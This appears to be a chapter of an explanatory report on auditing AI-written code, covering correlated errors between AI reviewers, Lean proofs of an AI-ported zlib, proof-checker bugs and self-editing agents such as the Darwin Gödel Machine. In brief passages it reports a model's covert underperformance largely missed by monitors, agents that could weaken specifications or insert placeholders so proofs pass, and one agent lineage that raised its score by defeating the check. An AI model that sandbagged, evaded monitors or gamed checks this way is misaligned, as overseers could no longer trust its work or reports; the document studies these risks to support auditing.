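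Relying on AI can also leave a programmer less able to review code. For *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 software developers a learning task, let a randomly chosen group use AI, and then tested everyone without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI group's test scores were 17% lower and that the group did not finish the task significantly faster. Within the AI group, developers who handed the work over to the AI scored lowest.

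The difference is 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen developer who worked without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. If AI had no effect on scores, a difference this large would arise by chance in about one trial in a hundred.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the company data, but the trial measured learning over a single task. It didn't test whether experienced developers become worse at reviewing code they already know. The result matters most for new staff and for anyone reviewing a part of the program that only agents have worked on. The comparison within the AI group is weaker evidence, because the developers chose how much to delegate, and those who already understood less may have delegated more.

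### Whether one model can vouch for another

If people can't read everything, a company might add a second AI reviewer. As with Codex's reviewers, the gain depends on whether their errors are independent, which means that knowing one reviewer missed a fault tells you nothing about whether the other missed it too. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the events that the first and second reviewers miss a fault. In general,

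$$P(M_1 \text{ and } M_2) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1),$$

where the last term is the chance that the second reviewer misses a fault that the first has missed. Suppose that each misses 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, the last term is also 0.2, and together they miss $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the last term is 1, and together they miss 20%.

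Even two quite different models would probably both miss more than 4% of faults, because some faults are harder for everyone. Suppose half of all faults are easy and neither reviewer misses them, while each misses 40% of the hard half, or 20% of all faults. If their misses among the hard faults are independent, both will miss $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, or 8% of all faults, twice the figure for errors that are independent across all faults.

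Two copies of Claude probably have much more in common than that. A fresh context helps with mistakes that come from the conversation, such as when the author has convinced itself that a bad design is good, but it doesn't remove habits from training. If Claude tends to treat a missing value as zero when it writes code, it may well accept the same choice when it reviews code.

paddo makes this objection to Anthropic's process, in which every AI reviewer is Claude, and offers some data. In paddo's own logs, a second model had reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and in 29 of them it found a serious bug. If even half of those bugs were real, the two models' errors were far from identical. The logs come from one developer, however, who may have asked for a second opinion mainly on difficult changes. They also don't show how many of the 29 bugs another run of Claude would have found.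 A fair test would plant known faults in a set of changes, give each change to Claude twice and to Claude and another model once each, and compare how many faults each pair missed.

A human reviewer may not be independent of the agents either. A reviewer who sees that several agents have approved a change has a reason to skim it, and will then tend to miss whatever they missed. Writing down an opinion before seeing the agents' comments would reduce this problem, but it would take up the time that Anthropic is trying to save.

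All of this assumes honest mistakes, but a model may also do poor work without revealing it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models.

One model can therefore give useful evidence about another's code, but its approval adds less assurance than a second reviewer normally would. Tests can give stronger evidence because they don't rely on a model's opinion, and Osmani recommends several kinds. In a differential test, a program runs the old and new versions of some code on the same inputs and lists every difference in the results. For `late_fee`, the list would contain only unreturned books, for which the old version crashed and the new one returned zero. A librarian could see from the list that the agent had decided to charge no late fee on those books.

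In a property test, someone states a rule that must always hold, and a program tries to break it with many generated inputs. For example, the rule could be that the borrower is charged more than nothing for a book still missing after its due date. A fee of zero would fail at once. An agent that writes both the rule and the code could make the same mistake in each, but a person can check a one-sentence rule without reading the function.

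## Replacing reading with proof, in a compression library written by AI

A property test tries a rule on many inputs, while a proof can establish it for every input. In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in a language called Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. To check that one property, an auditor can read the statement the agents proved instead of the program's code.

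### How a computer checks a proof

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and a proof. The specification states exactly what the implementation must do, and the proof is a series of logical steps showing that it does. A small program called the checker goes through the steps and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

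A specification for the library's `late_fee` could be

$$\text{for all } d \text{ and } r:\quad r > d \;\Rightarrow\; \text{fee}(d, r) = 20 \times (r - d),$$

where $d$ is the day the book was due, $r$ is the day it came back, the fee is in cents, and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". To prove this, an agent would replace $\text{fee}(d, r)$ with the function's code, use the assumption $r > d$ to pick the branch for late books, and show that this branch computes $20 \times (r - d)$. If someone changed the rate in the code to 25 cents, the last step would fail and the checker would reject the proof.

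This specification covers only books with a return date, so the version of `late_fee` that charges nothing for an unreturned book satisfies it. Adding the property test's rule for missing books would make that version impossible to prove correct, but somebody would have to think of the rule first.

The checker applies the same rules to every proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), recommends a checker of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to examine completely.

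### The port and its central theorem

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert the zlib compression library to Lean. Claude had no special training in proving theorems. According to de Moura, it first wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, which passed zlib's existing tests, then stated and proved that version's main properties. The last step, a faster version with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still unfinished in February. The conversion took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026).

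*An implementation of Deflate in Coq* (Senjak and Hofmann, 2016) had already described a verified implementation of the main algorithm in zlib. This project was new in that an AI did most of the work.

Let $C(x, \ell)$ be the result of compressing data $x$ at compression level $\ell$, let $D$ be the decompression function, and let $|x|$ be the size of $x$ in bytes. The central theorem is

$$\text{for all } x \text{ and } \ell:\quad |x| < 2^{30} \;\Rightarrow\; D(C(x, \ell)) = \text{ok}(x).$$

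In words, if the data is smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes), compressing and then decompressing it succeeds and returns the same data. This statement takes four lines of Lean. Tests could never cover every case, since there are more than $10^{240}$ possible inputs of just 100 bytes.

The original request did not include the size limit. According to de Moura, Claude's proof relied on a bounded number of steps, and Claude chose an input limit that let it finish the proof. Someone who knew only the plain-language goal might assume that the proof covered a two-gigabyte backup file, but reading the theorem would show that it didn't.

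### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem would still be true if $C$ and $D$ both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't establish that $C$'s output is smaller than its input or that other programs can read that output. Evidence for those properties has to come from elsewhere, such as the test suite.

The theorem also covers only data that the library compressed. A web browser mostly decompresses data that other programs compressed, and some of it may be damaged or malicious. $D$ could return the wrong bytes for all such data without contradicting the theorem. A stronger specification would define the right result for every file, but the written standard doesn't fully settle what that is. Senjak and Hofmann found unclear points in it, and Nayuki, in *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*, describes writing a decompressor from the standard alone and having to watch for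 cases it omits. Whoever writes the specification has to decide how to handle them.

The theorem also doesn't cover speed or memory use, so a decompressor that took a year to run would satisfy it. *We have proof automation now* (2026), a post on the blog ImperialViolet, reports that its author's experimental Lean decompressor for another format, Zstandard, ran ten times slower than the standard tool. The documentation for kim-em's *lean-zip*, the zlib port, warns that its streaming functions set no limit on output, so a small malicious file could expand until the computer ran out of memory. It also warns that a local attacker could redirect files while the library unpacks an archive.

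The library also includes bindings to the original C code, and a program can call those instead of the Lean version. An auditor therefore has to check that the program calls the functions named in the theorem.

### Where the fuzzers found bugs

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for failures. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes having a Claude agent fuzz the library in spring 2026. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The C bindings were also removed. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105.8 million runs, and found two bugs.

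One was in the archive parser, which reads ZIP files. A 156-byte file could specify a data size of several exabytes, and the parser would try to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the file's real size. This crashed the program. None of the theorems covered the parser.

The other lay beneath it, in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n + 24$. On most computers these numbers can go no higher than $2^{64} - 1$ before they start again from zero, so for the largest possible $n$ the runtime reserved

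$$(2^{64} - 1 + 24) \bmod 2^{64} = 23$$

bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. The proofs assume that the runtime works, just as they assume that the compiler does.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem, and the fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. Much of the credit for that good result belongs to Lean rather than the theorem, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any ordinary program. The unproved archive parser had none of its own either. The fuzzing tools mainly detect crashes and memory errors, so they could easily miss a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing. The theorem rules out that failure for data the library compressed itself.

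### Bugs in the checker

A fault in the checker is more serious, because it could let through a false proof about any program. Lean's developers fixed two such faults in July 2026. Someone found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). It let a malicious program running alongside the checker get any statement accepted, but didn't affect Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. The second fault did affect Comparator, according to the notes from six days later (Lean, 2026).

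In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean made it accept a tiny false proof of the theorem, whereas Anthropic's genuine formal proof is 13 million lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next one.

An auditor can reduce this risk by running several independently written checkers, much as a second compiler helps to test the first. Slides from June (Lean, 2026) list at least three alternatives to the main checker. One of them, nanoda, didn't share the second July fault, but it had an unrelated fault, and a single proof could exploit both. Such proofs are unlikely to arise by accident, but they are a greater concern when an agent is rewarded for every proof the checker accepts.

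### Rechecking after every edit

A human review applies only to the version the reviewer read, but a theorem about a program can stay the same while agents rewrite the program many times. The build runs the proof checker again after each rewrite. If the agent changed only the program and its proof, a person who has already read the theorem doesn't have to read anything new.

The proof usually needs repair when the code changes. This used to take a lot of work. ImperialViolet recalls that the developers of seL4, an operating-system core verified by hand, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Agents can now do much of this work. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that fixes a fault in a compiler and then updates the affected correctness proofs automatically.

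An agent that can't repair a proof might change what it proves. It could add a convenient condition, assume the conclusion as an axiom, or leave a placeholder called `sorry` where the proof should be. The file may then compile without proving the intended statement. *AXLE* (2026), a set of tools for checking Lean proofs, guards against this by comparing the agent's file with a separate file of fixed statements.

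Some changes to a specification are legitimate, and a person has to read those. In slides from May, de Moura still showed the zlib theorem with its one-gibibyte limit. By June, Lean's slides had a new version, in which the caller gives the decompressor a maximum output size $m$:

$$\text{for all } x,\, \ell \text{ and } m:\quad |x| \le m \;\Rightarrow\; D(C(x, \ell), m) = \text{ok}(x).$$

The new theorem is an improvement because it covers data of any size, as long as the caller sets $m$ high enough. It doesn't prove that the decompressor never produces more than $m$ bytes, although a reader might think it does. A decompressor that ignored $m$ would still satisfy the theorem. Protecting against files that expand enormously requires a second theorem, that for any input $y$, if $D(y, m) = \text{ok}(x)$, then $|x| \le m$.

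An outdated condition can also survive in a specification. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, used OpenAI's Codex to update the proof of a garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. The old proof assumed that older objects never point to newer ones, but the new version had to allow such pointers. The checker had already accepted the main theorem when an audit found the old assumption still in part of the specification, so the proof would have excluded the case that the update was meant to cover.

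A theorem's meaning can change while its text stays the same. If it refers to a function called `is_late` and an agent edits that function, the theorem is now a different claim. An auditor therefore needs alerts for changes to the specification and to any definition it uses.

Agents still need some freedom, because a large proof contains many intermediate statements that only the agents use. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), the agent could correct the internal specifications that agents had generated, but not the executable code or the public contracts, which define what the library guarantees to its users. Humans then need to read only the statements that matter outside the proof.

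### How well models write proofs and specifications

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents built around Anthropic's Fable 5. The system proved or disproved all 189 tasks in one older benchmark and 597 of 600 in another.

It did much worse on statements about Rust programs translated automatically into Lean. Given 30 minutes per statement, it proved 52.7% of 2,000. Real programs store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so these proofs have to rule out overflows like the one in Lean's runtime. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts. An auditor can't tell from a failed attempt whether the statement is false or just hard to prove.

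Whole repositories are even harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects with fixed specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27. Agents sometimes made the job easier by choosing a simpler program that met the same specification. This is allowed, but if the specification doesn't cover speed, the program may be too slow to use. On the harder projects, agents' rewrites broke proofs elsewhere in the repository.

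Agents can also verify C code that people wrote years ago. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the library underlying XZ Utils, which an attacker compromised in 2024. For one function of 338 lines, the agents wrote 183,268 lines of proof, which would take a person about 458 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. People wrote and reviewed the specifications and had to approve any change to what the specifications meant. The work exposed an operation that the C language leaves undefined. But the proofs don't show that the functions always finish, and they don't cover the code that reads the .xz file format.

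Specifications may now be the weaker part, including those that people write. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used agents to examine CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with specifications written by human experts, and found that 80 of the specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

Many of the errors were slips in the formal language. In 15 problems, the specification used "and" where it needed "if ... then". For `late_fee`, this mistake would turn "if a book is late, the fee is 20 cents a day" into "every book is late and the fee is 20 cents a day". No program can satisfy the second version, because some books come back on time.

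The models did better at writing specifications. Over several attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a valid one for 98.8% of the problems. The agents judged the validity of their own specifications, and the researchers then inspected Claude's results. These are short textbook problems with clear descriptions, so the rate would probably be lower for a business program whose owner hasn't decided what it should do.

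Proving programs correct revealed only about half of the flawed specifications. In 34 cases, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met a flawed specification. Comparing the human specification with one written independently by a model exposed most of the errors. The library could do the same before it asks for a proof. If one specification set no fee for a lost book and the other set the fee at the replacement price, the librarian would see that somebody had to decide what to charge.

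## The Darwin Gödel Machine and later agents that rewrite their own code

In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. The self-editing agents that researchers have since built rely on tests instead. They also keep a copy of each working version, so an auditor can see how the program changed and check whether later versions edit code better than earlier ones.

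### From proof to tests

A Gödel machine begins with a formal goal and a set of axioms, statements it may take as true, which describe its hardware, its surroundings and its own code. The goal is to maximise a utility function, such as the machine's expected total future reward. According to Schmidhuber's account in *2006* (2007), part of the software searches possible pairs of a proof and a program. When it finds a proof that running the program will change the machine's code in a way that raises utility, the machine runs the program.

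The change can replace any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs. The proof requirement reduces the risk, because the proof must show that changing now is better than keeping the old code, which would go on searching for something better. If waiting were the better choice, no valid proof would exist. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, as judged by the utility function. But the guarantee depends on the axioms being correct, and the machine can never make a useful change whose benefit it can't prove.

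A coding agent can't meet this standard. Suppose the library's agent added a code-search tool to itself. To prove that the tool would help, it would have to prove how its base model would behave with the tool on tasks it had never seen. The zlib proofs were possible because four lines of Lean could state what the program had to do. Nobody can write such a statement about how a language model will react to a new tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

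The original Gödel machine had to prove that a change to its code would be beneficial before making it. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes the change and tests the new version on a benchmark. This gives up the guarantee of improvement, since the score covers only the tasks in the benchmark and a lucky run can look like an improvement.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run shell commands and can view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration then has five steps:

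1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general feature that might have helped.
3. The parent receives the proposal in the form of an issue report and edits its own code to add the feature. The result is the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
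5. If the child runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The rule for picking parents favours agents that score well and have few children. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that agent $i$ solves and $n_i$ is the number of its working children, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

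and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for all eligible agents. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children gets $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. An agent that solves only 20% but has no children gets about 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to pick it. Evolution works in a similar way, with many lines of descent continuing at once, which explains the "Darwin" in the name.

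The agent could change its own tools, prompts and workflow, but not the base model, the tests, the archive's rules or the method for selecting parents. It also could not change the diagnosis in step 2, where another model used a prompt written by people to identify what the agent needed. The agent then wrote the edits itself.

That other model also saw the benchmark's private tests, which the agent never saw while solving tasks, so its proposals could in principle have passed answers to the agent. Zhang and colleagues prompted it for improvements that weren't specific to any issue or repository, and they found no sign of memorised solutions when they read the logs and patches. Still, an auditor shouldn't describe those tests as fully hidden.

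### The run without self-improvement

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified is the set of Python issues that METR later used in its study of maintainers, and Polyglot has programming exercises in six languages. The researchers also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
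|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores come from subsets of the benchmarks. On all of Polyglot, the system raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%, a smaller gain than on the 50 tasks in the table. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the smaller one wasn't easier for it. But the winning agent's score on those 50 tasks was the highest of many noisy scores, and the highest is usually inflated by luck. The 50.0% on SWE-bench may be inflated in the same way, since the search also used those tasks to rank agents.

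The third row of the table matters most for recursive self-improvement. In the full system, each parent edits itself, so a better tool in one generation helps write the next. In the comparison run, the archive still grows and children still inherit their parents' code, but the unimproved first agent writes every edit, so the score can rise only because useful changes accumulate. That run gained 19 points on SWE-bench. The full system gained 11 points more, which is the evidence that later agents were better editors.

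The number of children that could still edit code is more direct evidence. In the full system, 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) could, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the first agent made every edit. Later agents apparently broke their own code less often. Self-editing alone wasn't enough, though, because agents also edited themselves in the run without an archive, and only 32.5% of their children could still edit code. Without an archive, the system had to build on its latest working version, however poor.

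Always choosing the best agent as the parent also removed nearly all the benefit of self-editing. That version scored 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 39.0% for the run with a fixed editor.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Luck in the full system's runs is therefore unlikely to explain the ten-point gap on Polyglot, but the spread for the other versions, and for any version on SWE-bench, is not reported. Second, although each version had 80 iterations, the full system cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench and the run with a fixed editor about $10,000. Some of the extra money probably went on testing, because good agents moved on to larger test sets. The better agents also cost more to run, so they may have been better editors partly because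 they did more work on each edit.

Most of the changes were ordinary engineering. The agent gained the ability to view a file by line number and to replace one piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. It also began to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. A more precise editing tool should help an agent edit its own code as well as other people's, while repeated attempts may raise only its score.

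How much a harness helps depends on the model inside it. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best harness from the SWE-bench run, its SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. The best harness from the Polyglot run raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, a gain of about three exercises out of 225. They had tested that run's agents with OpenAI's o3-mini, so much of the harness's improvement may have been specific to that model.

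SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of such progress. Its issues and their solutions are public, and Zhang and colleagues thought in 2025 that models had probably seen them in training. The tasks are mostly in Python and often short. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Newer models also do well on it with hardly any harness. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simple starting agent using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset before making any edits to itself.

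### What an auditor can do with the archive

For each agent in the archive, the system records the parent, the patch that produced it and its test results. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish all of this, along with the prompts and logs. An auditor can start from the best agent, trace its ancestors back to the first agent, and read only the patches on that path. If the agent does something odd, the auditor can run its ancestors one by one to find the version where the behaviour began. The auditor can also rerun the same tests on any two versions, as long as the base model is still available.

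The archive keeps useful low-scoring versions that a team might otherwise delete. On the way to the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below the parent's, at iterations 4 and 56, before rising to a new high. Someone who saw only the successful versions might credit the whole rise to the patch that came with it, even though an earlier change that lowered the score may have made that patch possible.

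Every edit also has a written reason, because each one began with a proposal from o1. An auditor can compare the proposal with the patch to see whether the code does what was proposed. In a separate experiment, one lineage raised its score by defeating the check instead of solving the problem, and the recorded patch showed this.

The archive is an incomplete record, though, because children that can't edit code never enter it. On SWE-bench this left out 39 of the 80 attempts, which an auditor would have to look for in the logs. The Darwin Gödel Machine also doesn't require anyone to approve a patch before the child starts producing children of its own, so a bad change can spread to many descendants before anyone reads it. Ouroboros, the subject of the next section, has a review before each self-edit.

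### From the first agent to #16

The Mendel Gödel Machine has a lineage short enough to read in full. Its self-edits use more evidence than those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which start from one failed task. The system can give an agent its logs from two different tasks, so the agent can look for a weakness common to both. It can also show the agent how one from another lineage approached the same task. In both cases the agent then edits its own code. Liu and colleagues name these methods after terms from genetics, but the methods don't splice one agent's code into another's.

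On 60 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent scored 50.8%. The run made 24 self-edits across all its lineages. The agent the system selected at the end, #16, scored 93.2% and was only three edits away from the starting agent.

The first edit, which produced agent #2, changed only the prompt. Under the new text, the agent had to read the tests and the stub files (skeletons of the program with names but no working code), implement exactly what they required, and never invent its own interface.

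The second edit produced #9, which divided the work into two phases. In the first, the agent writes no code but lists in JSON every class, function, parameter and error message that the tests expect. The patch's term for this list is "contract". In the second, the agent writes the program and marks six items on a checklist as pass or fail.

If the list isn't valid JSON, the program logs a warning and continues with a contract that has no classes or functions. The next prompt still describes the agent as "STRICTLY BOUND by the contract". Patel and colleagues found that other agents' code also filled in defaults like this.

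The third edit produced #16 and added a loop. After writing a solution, the program runs the tests and returns any failures to the model, which tries to repair the code. The program repeats this up to five times.

The loop decides whether the tests passed by checking their exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. By convention, zero means success. The patch sets the exit code to 0 in advance and changes it only if the phrase "exit code" and a number appear in the shell tool's output. Zero can therefore stand for either a real result or a missing one, which is the same fault as in `late_fee`. If the shell tool doesn't print that phrase, the loop will treat every failure as a pass, log "All tests passed!" and stop after the first round.

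The patch doesn't include the shell tool, so the fault may never occur in practice. But the patch's tests wouldn't reveal it, because they supply the exit code by hand and never run the lines that look for it. One test expects empty output with an exit code of 0 to count as a success. Another part of the patch counts the failed tests in the output, but the loop doesn't use that count.

An auditor could check whether the loop works in a few minutes by giving the shell tool a test that is bound to fail. The high score doesn't prove the loop works, because the model can also run tests itself in the second phase. If the loop turned out to be broken, the earlier edits would account for more of the score. Running #9 and #16 on the same tasks, and then #16 with the loop repaired, would show how much more.

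Liu and colleagues write that agents had no access to private tests or their results during the search, but they also describe #16 as running "the task's test suite" until it passes. If those tests overlap with the ones that decide the score, 93.2% isn't comparable with the scores of agents that had to submit solutions without knowing the test results. To check for overlap, an auditor would need to see which test files were in the agent's folder.

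The edits also helped on other benchmarks, but much less than on Polyglot, where the score rose 42 points. Without further edits, the final harness raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 16.7% to 26.7%, or six more tasks out of 60. On a version of SWE-bench in other languages, the score rose from 41.7% to 55.0%, or eight more tasks out of 60. A harness that Liu and colleagues evolved with an earlier method gained 27 points on Polyglot but solved two fewer SWE-bench Pro tasks than the starting agent.

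### Whether a better coder is a better self-editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself, since editing its own program is a coding task. Wenyi Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). Their indicator of an agent's potential for self-improvement is its clade metaproductivity, which measures how well its descendants perform. They borrowed the term "clade", meaning an ancestor together with all its descendants, from the biologist Julian Huxley.

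A simple estimate adds up all the test results in the clade. If agent $a$ and its descendants have passed $n_s$ tests and failed $n_f$, the estimate is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_f}.$$

Suppose agent X passes 5 of 10 tests, but its descendants pass only 10 of 40. Agent Y passes 3 of 10, and its descendants pass 28 of 40. X's own score is higher, 50% against 30%. But Y's clade, meaning Y and its descendants, has passed 31 of 50 tests (62%), while X's has passed 15 of 50 (30%). A system that selects only by an agent's own score would start the next edit from X, and one that selects by clade would probably start from Y.

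An agent like Y can easily arise. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) explains that some self-edits don't raise the benchmark score immediately. For example, clearer logs don't solve tasks by themselves, but they make the next fault easier to diagnose.

Benchmark scores predicted metaproductivity poorly. The score-based measures that two earlier systems used had correlations with it of only 0.28 and 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified, and 0.38 and 0.27 on Polyglot. Even at the highest of these correlations, the measure accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in metaproductivity (0.44 squared is about 0.19). The estimate from clades did much better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot, but it had an advantage because it already included some descendants' results.

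Using clades to choose parents let the Huxley-Gödel Machine search with 2.38 times less computing time than the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified. Its best agent solved 34 of 60 tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the better of the two earlier systems.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true metaproductivity of its agents could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system has only an estimate of metaproductivity, often based on a handful of descendants.

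These correlations are evidence against the premise, but metaproductivity isn't the same as editing ability. Y's descendants might do well because Y writes good edits, or because Y's code is a good starting point that any editor could improve. In terms of $G(A, P)$, the notation for editing ability, each agent $A$ edited a different program $P$. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to let X edit Y's code and Y edit X's.

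The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run gives another reason for doubt. In that run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the self-edits and o3-mini attempted the benchmark tasks. The best harness from the run raised o3-mini's score substantially, but it raised Claude's Polyglot score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, so by that measure the editor had hardly become a better coder. Yet the run in which the first agent made every edit finished ten points lower. If later agents were better editors, the editing model's Polyglot score barely reflected the improvement.

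Liu and colleagues argue that diagnosis matters more than coding skill. They repeated their SWE-bench experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised for programming, and its score rose from 33.3% to 41.7%. The smaller general model's score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%. On 60 tasks, those are gains of five and six tasks, which are too close to support a conclusion. The general model did fix a larger share of its remaining failures, but it had started with twice the score and was far ahead on LiveCodeBench, a separate coding test, so it may have been the better coder.

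Their ablations on Polyglot, which kept the model and the number of tests the same, are better evidence that diagnosis matters. Removing the comparison between two tasks lowered the final score from 93.2% to 79.7%, and removing the comparison between lineages lowered it to 74.6%. The model apparently wrote more useful edits when it had better evidence about what had gone wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

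### Making the editing procedure editable

If diagnosis matters so much, a fixed diagnosis step will limit how far an agent can improve. Jenny Zhang, who co-led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, addressed this with colleagues in a later project, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026). They also point out that the premise about coding does not apply to other tasks, since there is no reason to expect an agent that gets better at writing poetry to get better at editing its own program.

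A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as judging a paper. The meta agent reads the code and the earlier test results, decides what to change and edits the code. It can edit both the task agent and itself, including the instructions it follows when looking for improvements. In the main experiments, it could not change the base model, the tests or the method of choosing parents. These restrictions limit self-improvement, but they also let an auditor compare the scores of different versions.

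Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried the system on two tasks outside ordinary programming. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. The agents practised on writing rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each figure is the median of five runs on test tasks that the search hadn't used.

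| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The hyperagents did at least as well as a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for each task, although the differences weren't statistically significant. They did clearly better than the version in which the first meta agent made every edit.

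The zeros in the paper review column exaggerate the contrast. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers weren't in the required format, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that this doesn't mean the base model couldn't review papers. In a typical run, the first meta agent failed to solve this problem in 100 iterations. Part of the measured improvement therefore came from fixing the format. The robot task is a better comparison, because the starting agent occasionally produced a working reward function.

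To find out whether the meta agents had become better editors in general, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They measured a quantity called improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent $M$ starts with task agent $A$ and may produce up to $k$ new versions. If $A_{\text{best}}$ is the version that does best on a validation set, and $S$ is the score on separate test problems, then

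$$\text{imp@}k = S(A_{\text{best}}) - S(A).$$

The meta agent can't edit itself during this test, so the result reflects the editing ability it had at the start. This is close to the direct test of editing ability, $G(A, P)$, with a budget of $k$ attempts. With $k = 50$, the first meta agent had a median gain of 0.0. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine also had gains of about zero on the new task, though they had done well on the old ones. Hyperagents from the paper review and robot runs had large gains.

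A transferred hyperagent includes both its old task agent and its meta agent, so it could have performed better just because it started from better code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the two parts separately and found that the meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. With this control, which the metaproductivity results lacked, the transfer test is the strongest evidence among these systems that a self-editing agent can become better at editing. The meta agents had added useful procedures to their own code, such as keeping a memory between iterations and tracking which changes had worked.

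However, the mathematics task had the same formatting obstacle as paper review, and the starting agent again scored 0.0. A meta agent that had already learned to check answer formats would gain a lot from that habit alone. Repeating the test with a starting agent that formats its answers correctly would show how much of the advantage remains.

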